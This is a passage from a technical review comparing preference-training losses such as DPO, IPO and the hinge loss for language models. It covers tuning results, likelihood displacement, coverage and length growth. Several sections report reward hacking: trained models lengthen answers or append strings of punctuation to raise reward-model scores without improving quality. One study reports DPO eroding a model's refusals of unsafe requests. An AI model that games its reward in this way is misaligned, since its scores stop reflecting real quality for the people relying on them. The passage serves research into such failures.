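The hinge models deteriorated differently. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten likeliest next tokens (a measure of how evenly probability is spread among them) rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. Under the hinge method, the entropy kept rising while the total probability of those ten tokens fell, so the model picked unlikely tokens more often, which can make it switch languages mid-answer. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to different forms of regularization, and suggest monitoring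 both the entropy and the total probability to decide when to stop training.

The best checkpoint also depends on the test. On two sets of factual questions, models that gave higher probability to the chosen responses did better, even though they often scored lower on open-ended prompts. A single win rate can therefore make a model look overoptimized when it has kept more of its factual knowledge, or look fine when it has kept less.

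The usual training statistics can't replace such tests. In the Pythia experiment, the share of pairs with a positive margin had little or no correlation with the win rate under DPO and SLiC. Under IPO the correlation was weak, and it disappeared among models of the same size because it came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures. The value of the loss didn't predict the win rate any better.

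### What is left after tuning?

If IPO's advantage at equal β comes mostly from scale, it should disappear when each method uses its own best settings. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested this for DPO, IPO and six other methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tried at least six values of β for each method, usually with several learning rates, and used about 651 GPU-days in total. They didn't include a hinge loss.

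| Test | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B, win rate | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Six maths benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B, mean accuracy | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Six maths benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 14B, mean accuracy | 32.8% | 32.3% |

ArenaHard is a set of difficult general instructions, and a language model judges the answers. The summary result uses 500 comparisons, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, far more than the gap between the methods. Both win rates are also so high that there is little room for a difference. A program can check the answers to the maths benchmarks, which removes the judge as a source of bias. DPO's half-point lead on the 14-billion-parameter model is somewhat larger than the spread between random seeds would explain, but small compared with the more than eight points that either method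 adds to the supervised model's 24.0%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that, after tuning, every method performs about as well as DPO or worse. On ArenaHard with the 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO and ORPO scored higher than DPO, at 21.5% and 20.9%, although their confidence intervals overlap with DPO's. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-corrected score of all eight methods on AlpacaEval 2, a second instruction benchmark.

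For the 8-billion-parameter model, they also plotted the best quality each method reached at each level of KL divergence, using the best learning rate at each β. DPO and IPO were among the four methods that reached the highest quality, and the confidence intervals overlapped throughout. So IPO again had no clear advantage at equal KL. Neither method divides log-probabilities by response length in this study, so a difference in normalization can't be hiding an advantage.

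The best settings also fit the scale explanation. Gorbatovski and colleagues write IPO with a target of 1/(2β), so the table lists twice their β values to match the form (u − 1)².

| Setup | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO (doubled) | Ratio | IPO's target Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 | 500 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 500 |
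| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 500 |
| Maths, Qwen 7B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Maths, Qwen 14B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 100 |

The best β for DPO was never smaller than the best β for IPO, and the ratio of the two had a geometric mean of 2.8. This is close to the range of 2 to 2.7 that the ideal margins predict for agreement of up to 90%. The individual ratios are imprecise because neighbouring values of β in the sweep differed by up to a factor of five, and the best learning rates for the two methods sometimes differed.

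The last column shows a limit of this evidence. On UltraFeedback, IPO did best with a target of 500, which most pairs may never have come near in one pass through the data. The largest average margin in Kruzhilov's sweep was 152. At that margin, the squared loss with a target of 500 still has 70% of its initial push, and the logistic loss with β = 0.003 has 78%. Neither loss is close to saturating, so both are almost linear and push every pair about equally hard. The learning rate and the length of training then limit how far the model moves. Equal scores under these conditions are weak evidence about what happens in the tails.

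The maths runs with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model are more informative. IPO's best target there was only 10, which many pairs may well have reached, but IPO's accuracy was within a quarter of a point of DPO's.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between pairwise and pointwise losses. Pairwise losses, including DPO and IPO, depend only on the gap between the two responses. Pointwise losses push the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately, whatever the gap. On ArenaHard with the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the four pointwise methods scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. This is the most extreme of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014.

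A pointwise loss keeps moving both scores on pairs that are already in the right order, and their explanation is that this takes up capacity the model could have used on harder pairs. If so, the push on well-ordered pairs does matter, but whether a loss saturates doesn't separate the good methods from the bad ones. One of the pointwise methods, Cal-DPO, has squared terms that pull each response back towards a fixed target, and it scored only 15.2%. But its best setting put those targets at about ±1,700, so it probably didn't saturate much either.

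Li (2026) compared eight training algorithms on models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* and found that their ranking changes with scale. A difference of a point or two between losses on a single model is therefore weak evidence that one loss is better in general.

### Is the squared loss a safer default?

Two losses that reach equal quality after tuning may not be equally easy to use. Few developers have hundreds of GPU-days for tuning, and the lopsided curve suggests that stopping too early does less harm than going too far. If the right β is unknown, a loss that moves the model half as far at the same β is the more cautious choice. The Pythia results support this, especially at 6.9 billion parameters, where IPO's quality held up across the tested range of β.

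This protection is weakest at small β, where developers would need it most, because the squared loss's target is then too far away to matter. Tang and colleagues saw hardly any difference there in how far the losses moved the model, and the decline that Shi and colleagues saw under IPO may be another example. At large β, the squared loss stops the model before it has learned much, which could be part of the reason IPO lost so heavily to DPO in Rho's experiment. The squared loss is a safer default only when its target is close enough for pairs to reach during training and far enough away to leave room for improvement, and developers usually have to find that range by experiment.

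## Why can a loss that stops at a margin still overoptimize?

The hinge and squared losses do not reward a margin beyond u = 1, yet models trained with them also got worse at high KL divergence. One reason is that a preference loss depends only on the margin between two responses. Once that margin reaches its target, the loss is at its minimum, even if the chosen response has become less probable and a response outside the dataset has become more probable.

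### Many models share the same margins

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with probability 1/3 under the reference model, and the dataset contains one pair, in which y₁ beat y₂. At β = 0.1, the hinge and squared losses are both zero for all three of these models:

| Model | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 1.10 |
| B | 50% | 0.002% | 50% | 0.41 |
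| C | 1% | 0.00005% | 99% | 1.04 |

In each model the odds of y₁ against y₂ have risen by a factor of exp(10), so Δ = 10 and u = 1. The logistic loss is also the same for all of them, at 0.31. Model C is harmless if y₃ is another good answer and useless if y₃ is nonsense, but its loss is equally low in both cases.

Rafailov and colleagues state this generally by writing each preference pair as a row of numbers, with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for every other possible response. Multiplying these rows by the list of log-ratios log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) gives the margins. There are far more possible responses than pairs, so many changes to the log-ratios leave every margin unchanged. The researchers conclude that the loss has infinitely many minimizers that put weight on responses outside the data, provided that every prompt has at least one unseen response and that some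 change confined to the responses in the data leaves every margin unchanged.

They consider the margin requirement harder to meet, and satisfy it with contradictory labels. In their example, one annotator prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and y₃ never appears. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest at Δ = 0. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieve this exactly, as do (0.001, 0.001, 0.998). The probabilities (0, 0, 1) achieve it only as a limit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The same probabilities minimize the hinge and squared losses.

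Contradictory labels aren't necessary. Subtracting the same constant from the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair never changes their margin, so the requirement always holds. Contradictory labels give the logistic loss a finite minimum, which the hinge and squared losses have without them.

A real language model can't change the probability of each response independently, because all responses share its parameters. To see where training moves probability in such a model, Rafailov and colleagues used a toy tree-shaped problem in which a small recurrent network makes three choices in a row, each among three options, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three demonstrations, then trained it on a single preference pair made from two of them. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

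Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, often concentrating on a few of them. The runs were noisy, and repeating DPO with the same β gave different trajectories, as expected when a loss has many equally good solutions. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) later averaged 100 runs of DPO on this problem and again found that sequences outside the data gained probability. It found the same with IPO. A single pair is an extreme case, but real preference datasets also cover only a tiny part of what a model could write.

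### How both responses can lose probability

Model C reached its margin while y₁ fell from 33% to 1%. Gradients explain how this can happen in training. Write g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of log π(chosen) and log π(rejected), s for the push on Δ, and η for the learning rate. After one small step on a pair,

change in log π(chosen) ≈ ηs · (‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋)

change in log π(rejected) ≈ −ηs · (‖g₋‖² − g₊ · g₋)

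The two responses answer the same prompt and often share words, so their gradients, g₊ for the chosen response and g₋ for the rejected one, tend to point in similar directions. When they do, changing one response's probability moves the other's in the same direction. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this coupling "gradient entanglement" in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. The chosen response loses probability whenever g₊ · g₋ exceeds ‖g₊‖², which can happen only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. The margin still grows, because the chosen response's change exceeds the rejected response's by ηs · ‖g₊ − g₋‖².

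For example, suppose g₊ has length 1, g₋ has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.6. Then g₊ · g₋ = 1.2, and each step lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.2 units and that of the rejected response by 2.8. If the gradients stay constant, the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 0.77 by the time Δ reaches 10, so the response has 46% of its original probability. At Δ = 50, it has 2%.

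The choice of loss affects only s, so all three losses move the chosen response in the same direction below the target margin. The hinge and squared losses stop at Δ = 10, which limits how far the chosen response falls but doesn't make it rise.

Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They found catastrophic cases even when training on one prompt with one-token answers.

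Their explanation begins with the model's last layer, which scores each token by multiplying a hidden vector, computed from the preceding text, with a vector belonging to that token. Suppose these vectors have a single dimension, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden value in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, which is also the direction of "Yes". The probabilities then change like this, from an invented starting point:

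| Margin Δ of "No" over "Never" | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.006% | 98% |

At β = 0.1, the hinge and squared losses would still push the margin up at Δ = 3, long after the model had switched to the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues found something similar in real models trained with DPO. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement, and they repeated each experiment on ten of them. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and variants of "Yes" gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39. They report similar findings with IPO, so a finite target margin didn't prevent the problem.

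For longer responses, a similarity score measures the risk of displacement. Let H₊ and H₋ be the sums of the hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The score is H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖², which has the same form as the condition on the gradients above. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement.

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss, a safeguard of the kind used in the original SLiC method.

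### When suppressing the rejected response ends the learning

All three losses push both responses in a pair equally hard. If the rejected response becomes improbable enough, the margin is large and the push fades, so the chosen response also stops gaining. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of the logistic loss. The weakness is greater in the hinge loss, where at β = 0.1 a fall of 10 in the rejected response's log-probability is enough to end training on that pair completely, even if the chosen response has gained nothing.

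Their remedy is to multiply the rejected response's log-ratio inside the loss by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1. The gate stays close to 1 while the rejected response is fairly probable and shrinks once its typical token probability drops below a threshold. Shrinking the gate weakens further suppression of the rejected response and slows the margin's growth, so the chosen response receives a useful push for longer.

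They measured the average change in log-probability for Pythia-410M, a very small model, on Anthropic's dialogue data:

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Margin gained | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| DPO with gate | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| IPO with gate | +0.96 | −6.46 | 7.43 | −1.46 |

IPO displaced far less probability than DPO, as its finite target would suggest. But although IPO and gated DPO increased the margin by exactly the same amount, the chosen response lost probability under IPO and gained it under gated DPO. The log probability of unrelated responses also fell more than five times as far under IPO as under gated DPO. We can therefore infer little from the margin alone about how the rest of the distribution changed.

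Under DPO, the lost probability went to outputs that were already the most likely. Mouiche and Bahi, following earlier work, call this the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax function, which turns token scores into probabilities. A training step that lowers one token's probability raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of these gains the most.

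There is less evidence that the fading push is the main cause. During the first 4,500 training examples, the average push fell by 43.5% under DPO and by about 25% with the gate. More than half of the original push remained, so learning had not ended for the average pair, though it may have for some. Results also varied a lot between models. On the same data, DPO lowered the chosen responses by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. Gated models won 52% to 69% of comparisons with their ungated counterparts, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts, too few to establish a modest gain in quality.

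### A penalty on the dataset is not a KL penalty

The squared loss's quadratic term u² penalizes any departure from the reference model, as the other smooth losses do near the start of training. But it may not prevent drift as measured by the KL divergence, because the loss averages u² over the pairs in the dataset, while the KL divergence averages over responses that the current model writes.

Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the average gradient of ½Δ² when both responses come from the current model. The KL and squared penalties therefore have the same form but differ in which responses they apply to. If the model starts to write a new kind of response, a true KL penalty acts on it immediately. The squared penalty acts on it only if shared parameters also change the margins of pairs in the dataset.

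A one-dimensional example, in which the responses are numbers, shows how the squared penalty can differ from the KL divergence. The reference distribution has three narrow humps, at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the model can only shift the whole distribution left or right by an amount c. The data come from three even narrower humps at randomly chosen places. The squared penalty and the KL divergence are both zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty also has local minima far from there. Gradient descent on the squared penalty could therefore settle where the KL divergence is large.

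A simple version of their setup shows why. Suppose all the data lie near 0 and 0.8, and the model shifts by 0.8. Two of its humps now sit where the reference model also has humps, so the log-ratios at the data points are small, and the average of ½Δ² is only about 0.08. The third hump has moved to 1.6, where the reference model has almost no probability. This raises the KL divergence to about 9.6, but the average of ½Δ² doesn't reflect it because no data points lie there.

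Tang and colleagues chose the example to make the penalties disagree, so it doesn't show how often they disagree in practice. They therefore tracked the squared penalty and the KL divergence while training models with 700 million parameters on summaries. At large β, when the model stayed close to the reference, the two rose together, each varying by a factor of about 100. Tang and colleagues note that the KL divergence covered a range ten times as large, but this is mostly because its values were larger. At small β, the squared penalty grew quickly and its relationship with the KL divergence became erratic.

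### Does coverage matter more than the tail?

If overoptimization comes from responses missing from the data, better coverage should help more than changing the loss's slope at large margins. Coverage is how well the dataset represents the responses that a good model, or the model being trained, would give.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty to keep a model within the region the data cover. They add a chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) instead of its logarithm. Suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 10%. This adds about 1.15 to the KL divergence but about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

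In practice, their method makes a small change to DPO, replacing the logarithm of each probability ratio z in the loss with z + log z. If the rejected response keeps its original probability, the chosen response must become 22,000 times as probable to reach u = 1 at β = 0.1 under DPO, but only about 9 times as probable under their method. They prove that the method can compete with any policy that the data cover well. The loss still depends on a difference, though, so it doesn't break the tie in the three-response example. When z is small, log z dominates, so lowering the rejected response's probability is still an easy way to increase the margin.

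In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a simplified model with linear features and Bradley-Terry preferences. They prove that any method that learns only from responses sampled at the start, whatever its loss, needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reduce its parameter error to ε. The coefficient C measures how poorly those responses cover the ideal policy, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with the distance to that policy.

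On-policy training needs far fewer comparisons. In each round, the current model writes new responses, annotators compare them, and the model trains on the results. If probability has moved to a bad response, that response appears in the data and can lose a comparison. The number of comparisons needed is roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), where R bounds the distance to the ideal policy. With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is about 5,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

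Their results are consistent with this, although they ran DPO only with the logistic loss. On Reddit summaries, DPO on a fixed set of responses levelled off early and got worse after the first pass, while on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three passes over fixed responses gave a length-corrected win rate of 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and three on-policy rounds gave 45.4%. The on-policy runs also received new labels in every round, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

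A larger dataset also allows a model to move further from the reference, but not by much. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the largest useful budget from about 7 to 13 and the bound on the gain by 37%.

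The bound holds however a method uses the comparisons, but it assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so learning about one response reveals nothing about another. Real models do generalize between responses. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true reward. Growth with √log M explained 99.2% of the variation for their smallest reward model, compared with 80.3% for √M. Growth with log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

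They didn't test direct preference training, but the result suggests that all three losses lack an adjustment for dataset size. At β = 0.1, the hinge and squared losses have the same target, Δ = 10, with 600 pairs as with 300,000. If the useful KL budget depends on the amount of data, developers have to adjust β or the length of training themselves.

### Moving the reference model during training

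A target margin limits change only relative to the reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested what they call trust-region training, in which the reference model also changes during training. In a soft update, they blend a fraction of the current model's parameters into the reference model at every step. In a hard update, they replace the reference model with the current model after a fixed number of steps.

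Updating the reference model largely removes the guarantee that IPO's squared loss was designed to give. After a hard update, every margin is zero again, and the loss pushes each pair toward a further margin of 1/β. Ten updates would allow a total margin ten times the original target. If the fixed target were what protects IPO from overoptimization, updating the reference model should make overoptimization worse.

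It did the opposite. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback:

| Method | Fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| DPO, ArenaHard | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| IPO, ArenaHard | 17.8% | 19.4% | 21.1% |

On Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, updating the reference model improved the win rate by 8.4% for DPO and 14.3% for IPO. In the tree problem, updating the reference reduced the probability of unseen sequences under both losses. With a smaller Pythia model, the trust-region versions also had better quality scores at the same KL divergence from the original model, so their gains didn't come only from staying closer to it.

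It is less clear why resetting the margins works. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the loss's curvature vanishes as margins grow, which makes an early fall in the probability of the chosen responses hard to reverse, and that resetting the margins restores the curvature. This explanation fits the logistic loss but not the squared loss, whose curvature in u is the same at every margin. For IPO, which uses the squared loss, the renewed push after each reset may matter more.

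Updating the reference model too quickly is harmful. On summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, a soft update with a blending fraction of 0.6 beat ordinary DPO by 46.6% to 41.2%, with the rest ties, but a fraction of 0.8 lost by 19.0% to 75.4%. Kim and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that if a method learns the same rewards again after every reset, their effect compounds, and the model eventually puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They tested REBEL, an on-policy method that uses a squared loss on reward differences and resets its reference model each round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

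The size of the trust-region gains also depends on how well the baselines were tuned. In the later tuning study described above, DPO and IPO with fixed reference models reached about 19% on ArenaHard using a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B. The trust-region versions reached 19% to 21% here, so careful tuning of the baselines might have closed much of the gap on that benchmark.

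## Does a loss that keeps pushing make responses longer?

Models trained with DPO often write longer answers than the model they started from, but there is little experimental evidence that the tail of the logistic loss is the cause. The data, and the choice between summing and averaging over tokens, seem to matter more. An effect from the tail is still plausible, because the log-ratio margin Δ sums changes over every token, so a long response can gain more than a short one. If chosen responses also tend to be longer, a model can keep widening margins just by favouring length. The logistic loss still rewards this after u = 1, where the hinge and squared losses stop.

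### How length turns into margin

Suppose training raises the average log-probability per token by 0.02 in both responses of a pair. A chosen response of 300 tokens gains 6 and a rejected response of 150 tokens gains 3, so Δ is 3 from length alone. At β = 0.1, this lowers the logistic loss from 0.69 to 0.55, although the model has learned nothing about quality. If the lengths are swapped, Δ is −3 and the loss rises to 0.85. Raising all log-probabilities this way therefore lowers the average loss only if chosen responses are longer on average.

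A small change per token can have a large effect on response length. A log-ratio of 0.02 per token multiplies a response's probability by exp(0.02 × length), before normalization. If the reference model's response lengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average length rises by 0.02 × s², which is 72 tokens when s = 60.

This arithmetic assumes a length gap between chosen and rejected responses in the data. In *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, Cho passes on reports from students that DPO can favour long responses even when there is no such gap. The reports are anecdotal, but they suggest a second cause of longer responses.

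### Small gaps in the data, large gaps in the output

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study length growth under DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. Chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, while the dialogue averages were 79.6 and 75.7. The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the data's typical range, and a smaller β made them longer.

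A gap of three tokens can cause growth on this scale even if every margin stays finite. Assume that length is the only feature the model can use, that both responses in a pair come independently from the reference model, and that lengths follow a bell curve with variance s². If chosen responses are longer by g tokens on average, each extra token raises the log-odds of winning by about g/s². The ideal logistic margin equals the log-odds, so the log-ratio per token is g/(βs²), and the average length grows by

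g/(βs²) · s² = g/β

At β = 0.1, training multiplies the gap by ten, which adds 27 tokens to the summaries and 39 to the dialogue answers. Responses from the optimal RLHF policy would lengthen by the same amount if its reward model had learned the same preference.

The squared and hinge losses also have finite ideal margins. For the summaries, the best fit adds about 13 tokens under the squared loss and about 60 under the hinge loss. The average hinge loss is lowest at a margin of 1 however slim the majority is, so training with it exaggerates a weak preference for length. By this calculation, a loss that saturates can lengthen responses more than the logistic loss does.

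The calculation gets the size of the growth roughly right, but it can't explain one result that Park and colleagues report. They measured the implicit reward, β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is the score that DPO in effect gives a response. It had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained model wrote. They conclude that the model extrapolates badly to text unlike its training data. If so, a saturating loss would do little to prevent longer responses, because it limits margins only on the pairs in the dataset.

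Some of that correlation is automatic, however. When a response comes from the trained model, its expected log-ratio per token is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. At 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer has a total log-ratio of about 10 and a 200-token answer about 20, even if the model isn't biased toward long answers.

The other result comes from training with a length penalty.

### What a length penalty changes

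Park and colleagues subtract α · |y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reward gives

log(1 + exp(−u − α(|chosen| − |rejected|)))

The penalty gives a head start to pairs whose chosen response is longer. With α = 0.01 and a chosen response 150 tokens longer than the rejected one, the head start is 1.5, which reduces the initial push from 0.5 to 0.18. If the chosen response is 150 tokens shorter, the initial push rises to 0.82. The same term could be added to the other losses. Under the hinge loss, the pair with the longer chosen response would start beyond the margin and receive no push.

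For the dialogue data, the calculation above gives a learned length preference of about 0.0007 per token. A penalty of 0.01 is 14 times as large, so it should have made answers much shorter than the starting model's, but they were still slightly longer. This suggests that the growth doesn't come only from a length preference fitted to the data, although training may also have been too short for the penalty to take full effect.

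The penalty reduced length and, at the same β, had no statistically significant effect on win rates, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. Penalized models trained at a small β gave responses about as long as those of ordinary DPO models trained at β = 0.5, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. A larger β also keeps responses short, but it limits every other kind of change.

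On dialogue at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO produced answers almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of the first epoch. Its win rate peaked there, while length and KL divergence continued to rise over the two epochs. Most margins are probably still small at that stage, and all three losses push pairs with small margins, so the early growth probably didn't depend on the tail. The tail could have contributed to the later growth. With the penalty, length hardly grew and the win rate improved throughout. The final penalized model had a higher win rate than the ordinary one, with less than 40% of its KL divergence and almost half its answer length.

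### Does length matter more as the model moves further?

If the tail were mainly responsible, the effect of length should build up as training pushes margins higher. Rafailov and colleagues tested how closely the two are related under DPO by fitting a straight line

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = γ · |y| + error

to responses sampled from each model on held-out prompts. They fitted a separate line for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained more of the variance at small KL divergences than at large ones, and much more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. Their hypothesis is that a model with limited capacity, or a limited KL budget, relies on simple features first, and length is one of the simplest.

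This counts against the idea that length becomes the dominant factor late in training, but it doesn't show that the effect of length shrinks. The share of variance explained by length can fall while γ rises. Suppose variation in length contributes a standard deviation of 2 to the log-ratios, and everything else also contributes 2. Length then explains half of the variance. If these contributions later grow to 6 and 12, length explains only 20%, although its effect has tripled. The automatic correlation described above doesn't explain the finding, because that correlation should strengthen as the KL divergence grows.

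Rafailov and colleagues also added Park and colleagues' length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed how win rate varied with KL divergence, but quality still rose and then fell, and the penalty may even have made the decline worse. The penalized model did better once results were corrected for length, but it did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL divergence. Overoptimization therefore exploits more than length.

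Shi and colleagues found no obvious link between the average length of a model's outputs and the log-probability of the chosen responses, at either 7 or 35 billion parameters. Chosen responses often lose probability during training, so steady lengthening would probably have produced some pattern. The test is indirect, though, because it uses the probability of the chosen response instead of the margin. It also mixes DPO and IPO runs, which summed over tokens, with hinge runs, which averaged over them.

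### Summing or averaging over tokens

Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length removes the margin that comes from length alone. In the first example, both responses have an average log-ratio of 0.02, so the difference is zero whatever their lengths.

Averaging the margin over tokens also changes what a fixed target means. At β = 0.1, the squared loss is smallest at Δ = 10. For two responses of 200 tokens, a summed margin of 10 requires an average difference of 0.05 per token. With averaging and the same β, the target becomes a difference of 10 per token, or 2,000 in total. No pair is likely to get near that, so the loss pushes at almost full strength throughout training, even though its target is still finite. Restoring the original target requires raising β by a factor of about 200, the length of the responses.

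Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, trained Llama 2 7B on Reddit summaries using DPO and IPO, each with summed and averaged log-likelihoods. They write that the averaged versions did best at ten times the original β, but the best values they list are 30 times higher, going from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO. This is close to the typical length of these summaries, about 37 tokens, as expected from the argument about targets.

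They also point out that Azar and colleagues didn't discuss whether to sum or average, and that Hugging Face's code for IPO averages. An early guide, Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*, told readers to use the development version of the library for IPO because of a "discrepancy", without explaining it. "IPO" at a given β is a different loss depending on whether the code sums or averages, which affects how to read published comparisons such as Hugging Face's *comparing dpo with ipo and kto*, whose models all start from the same 7-billion-parameter chat model. (KTO is a method that learns from responses rated individually rather than in pairs.)

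For both losses, Grinsztajn and colleagues found that averaging made summaries shorter at first. Over the first one and a half epochs, the averaged versions also achieved higher rewards than the summed ones at the same length. By the end of two epochs, however, their summaries had peaked at a greater length. Both versions produced some summaries that ended in long strings of punctuation, which raised the reward model's score without improving the summary, but the averaged versions did this more.

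A likely reason for the later growth is that averaging makes the loss, but not the model, neutral to length. If a 300-token response and a 150-token response both have an average log-ratio of 0.05, their total log-ratios are 15 and 7.5, so the longer response's probability has still risen by a much larger factor.

Other experiments have kept the logistic loss and changed only how it treats length. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced SimPO, which applies the logistic loss to average log-probabilities per token, with a target margin and no reference model. When they replaced the averages with sums, responses became 22% to 26% longer in three of four comparisons and 6% shorter in the other. The length-corrected win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% with one starting model and from 32.1% to 19.1% with the other.

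In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) divided DPO's log-ratios by length and called the result LN-DPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium on safety data and searched over many settings for each method. At the best settings, DPO's responses averaged 120 tokens. LN-DPO's were 16% shorter and SimPO's 23% shorter, with similar quality scores. A limit of 256 tokens per response could have hidden some of the growth. LN-DPO also had a 26% lower KL divergence, so its responses may have been shorter partly because the model had changed less in training. Among the best quarter of settings, LN-DPO produced very long responses more often than DPO did, so its advantage was not robust.

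*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces another variant of DPO, which changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood so that extra length counts for less. This variant cut output length by 10% to 40% while improving performance, so developers can shorten responses considerably without changing the logistic tail.

Length normalization doesn't always help. When Meng and colleagues added it to DPO, the length-corrected win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% on data with a strong length bias, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% on data where chosen and rejected responses were about equally long. Hugging Face offers a length-normalized logistic loss as an option in its training tool, but the summed version is the default.

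### Response lengths under the three losses

The most direct comparison of lengths also comes from Meng and colleagues, who trained DPO, IPO and SLiC on the same data. In the "Base" setups, they started from models with only supervised fine-tuning and used UltraFeedback's responses. In the "Instruct" setups, they started from finished chat models, sampled new responses from them and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The last row of the table uses labels from a stronger reward model. The figures are average answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues give no unit, but judging by their size, the figures are probably in characters.

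| Setup | Before training | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,380 | 1,525 |
| Llama 3 Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,856 | 1,540 |
| Mistral Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,024 | 2,088 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,983 | 1,977 |
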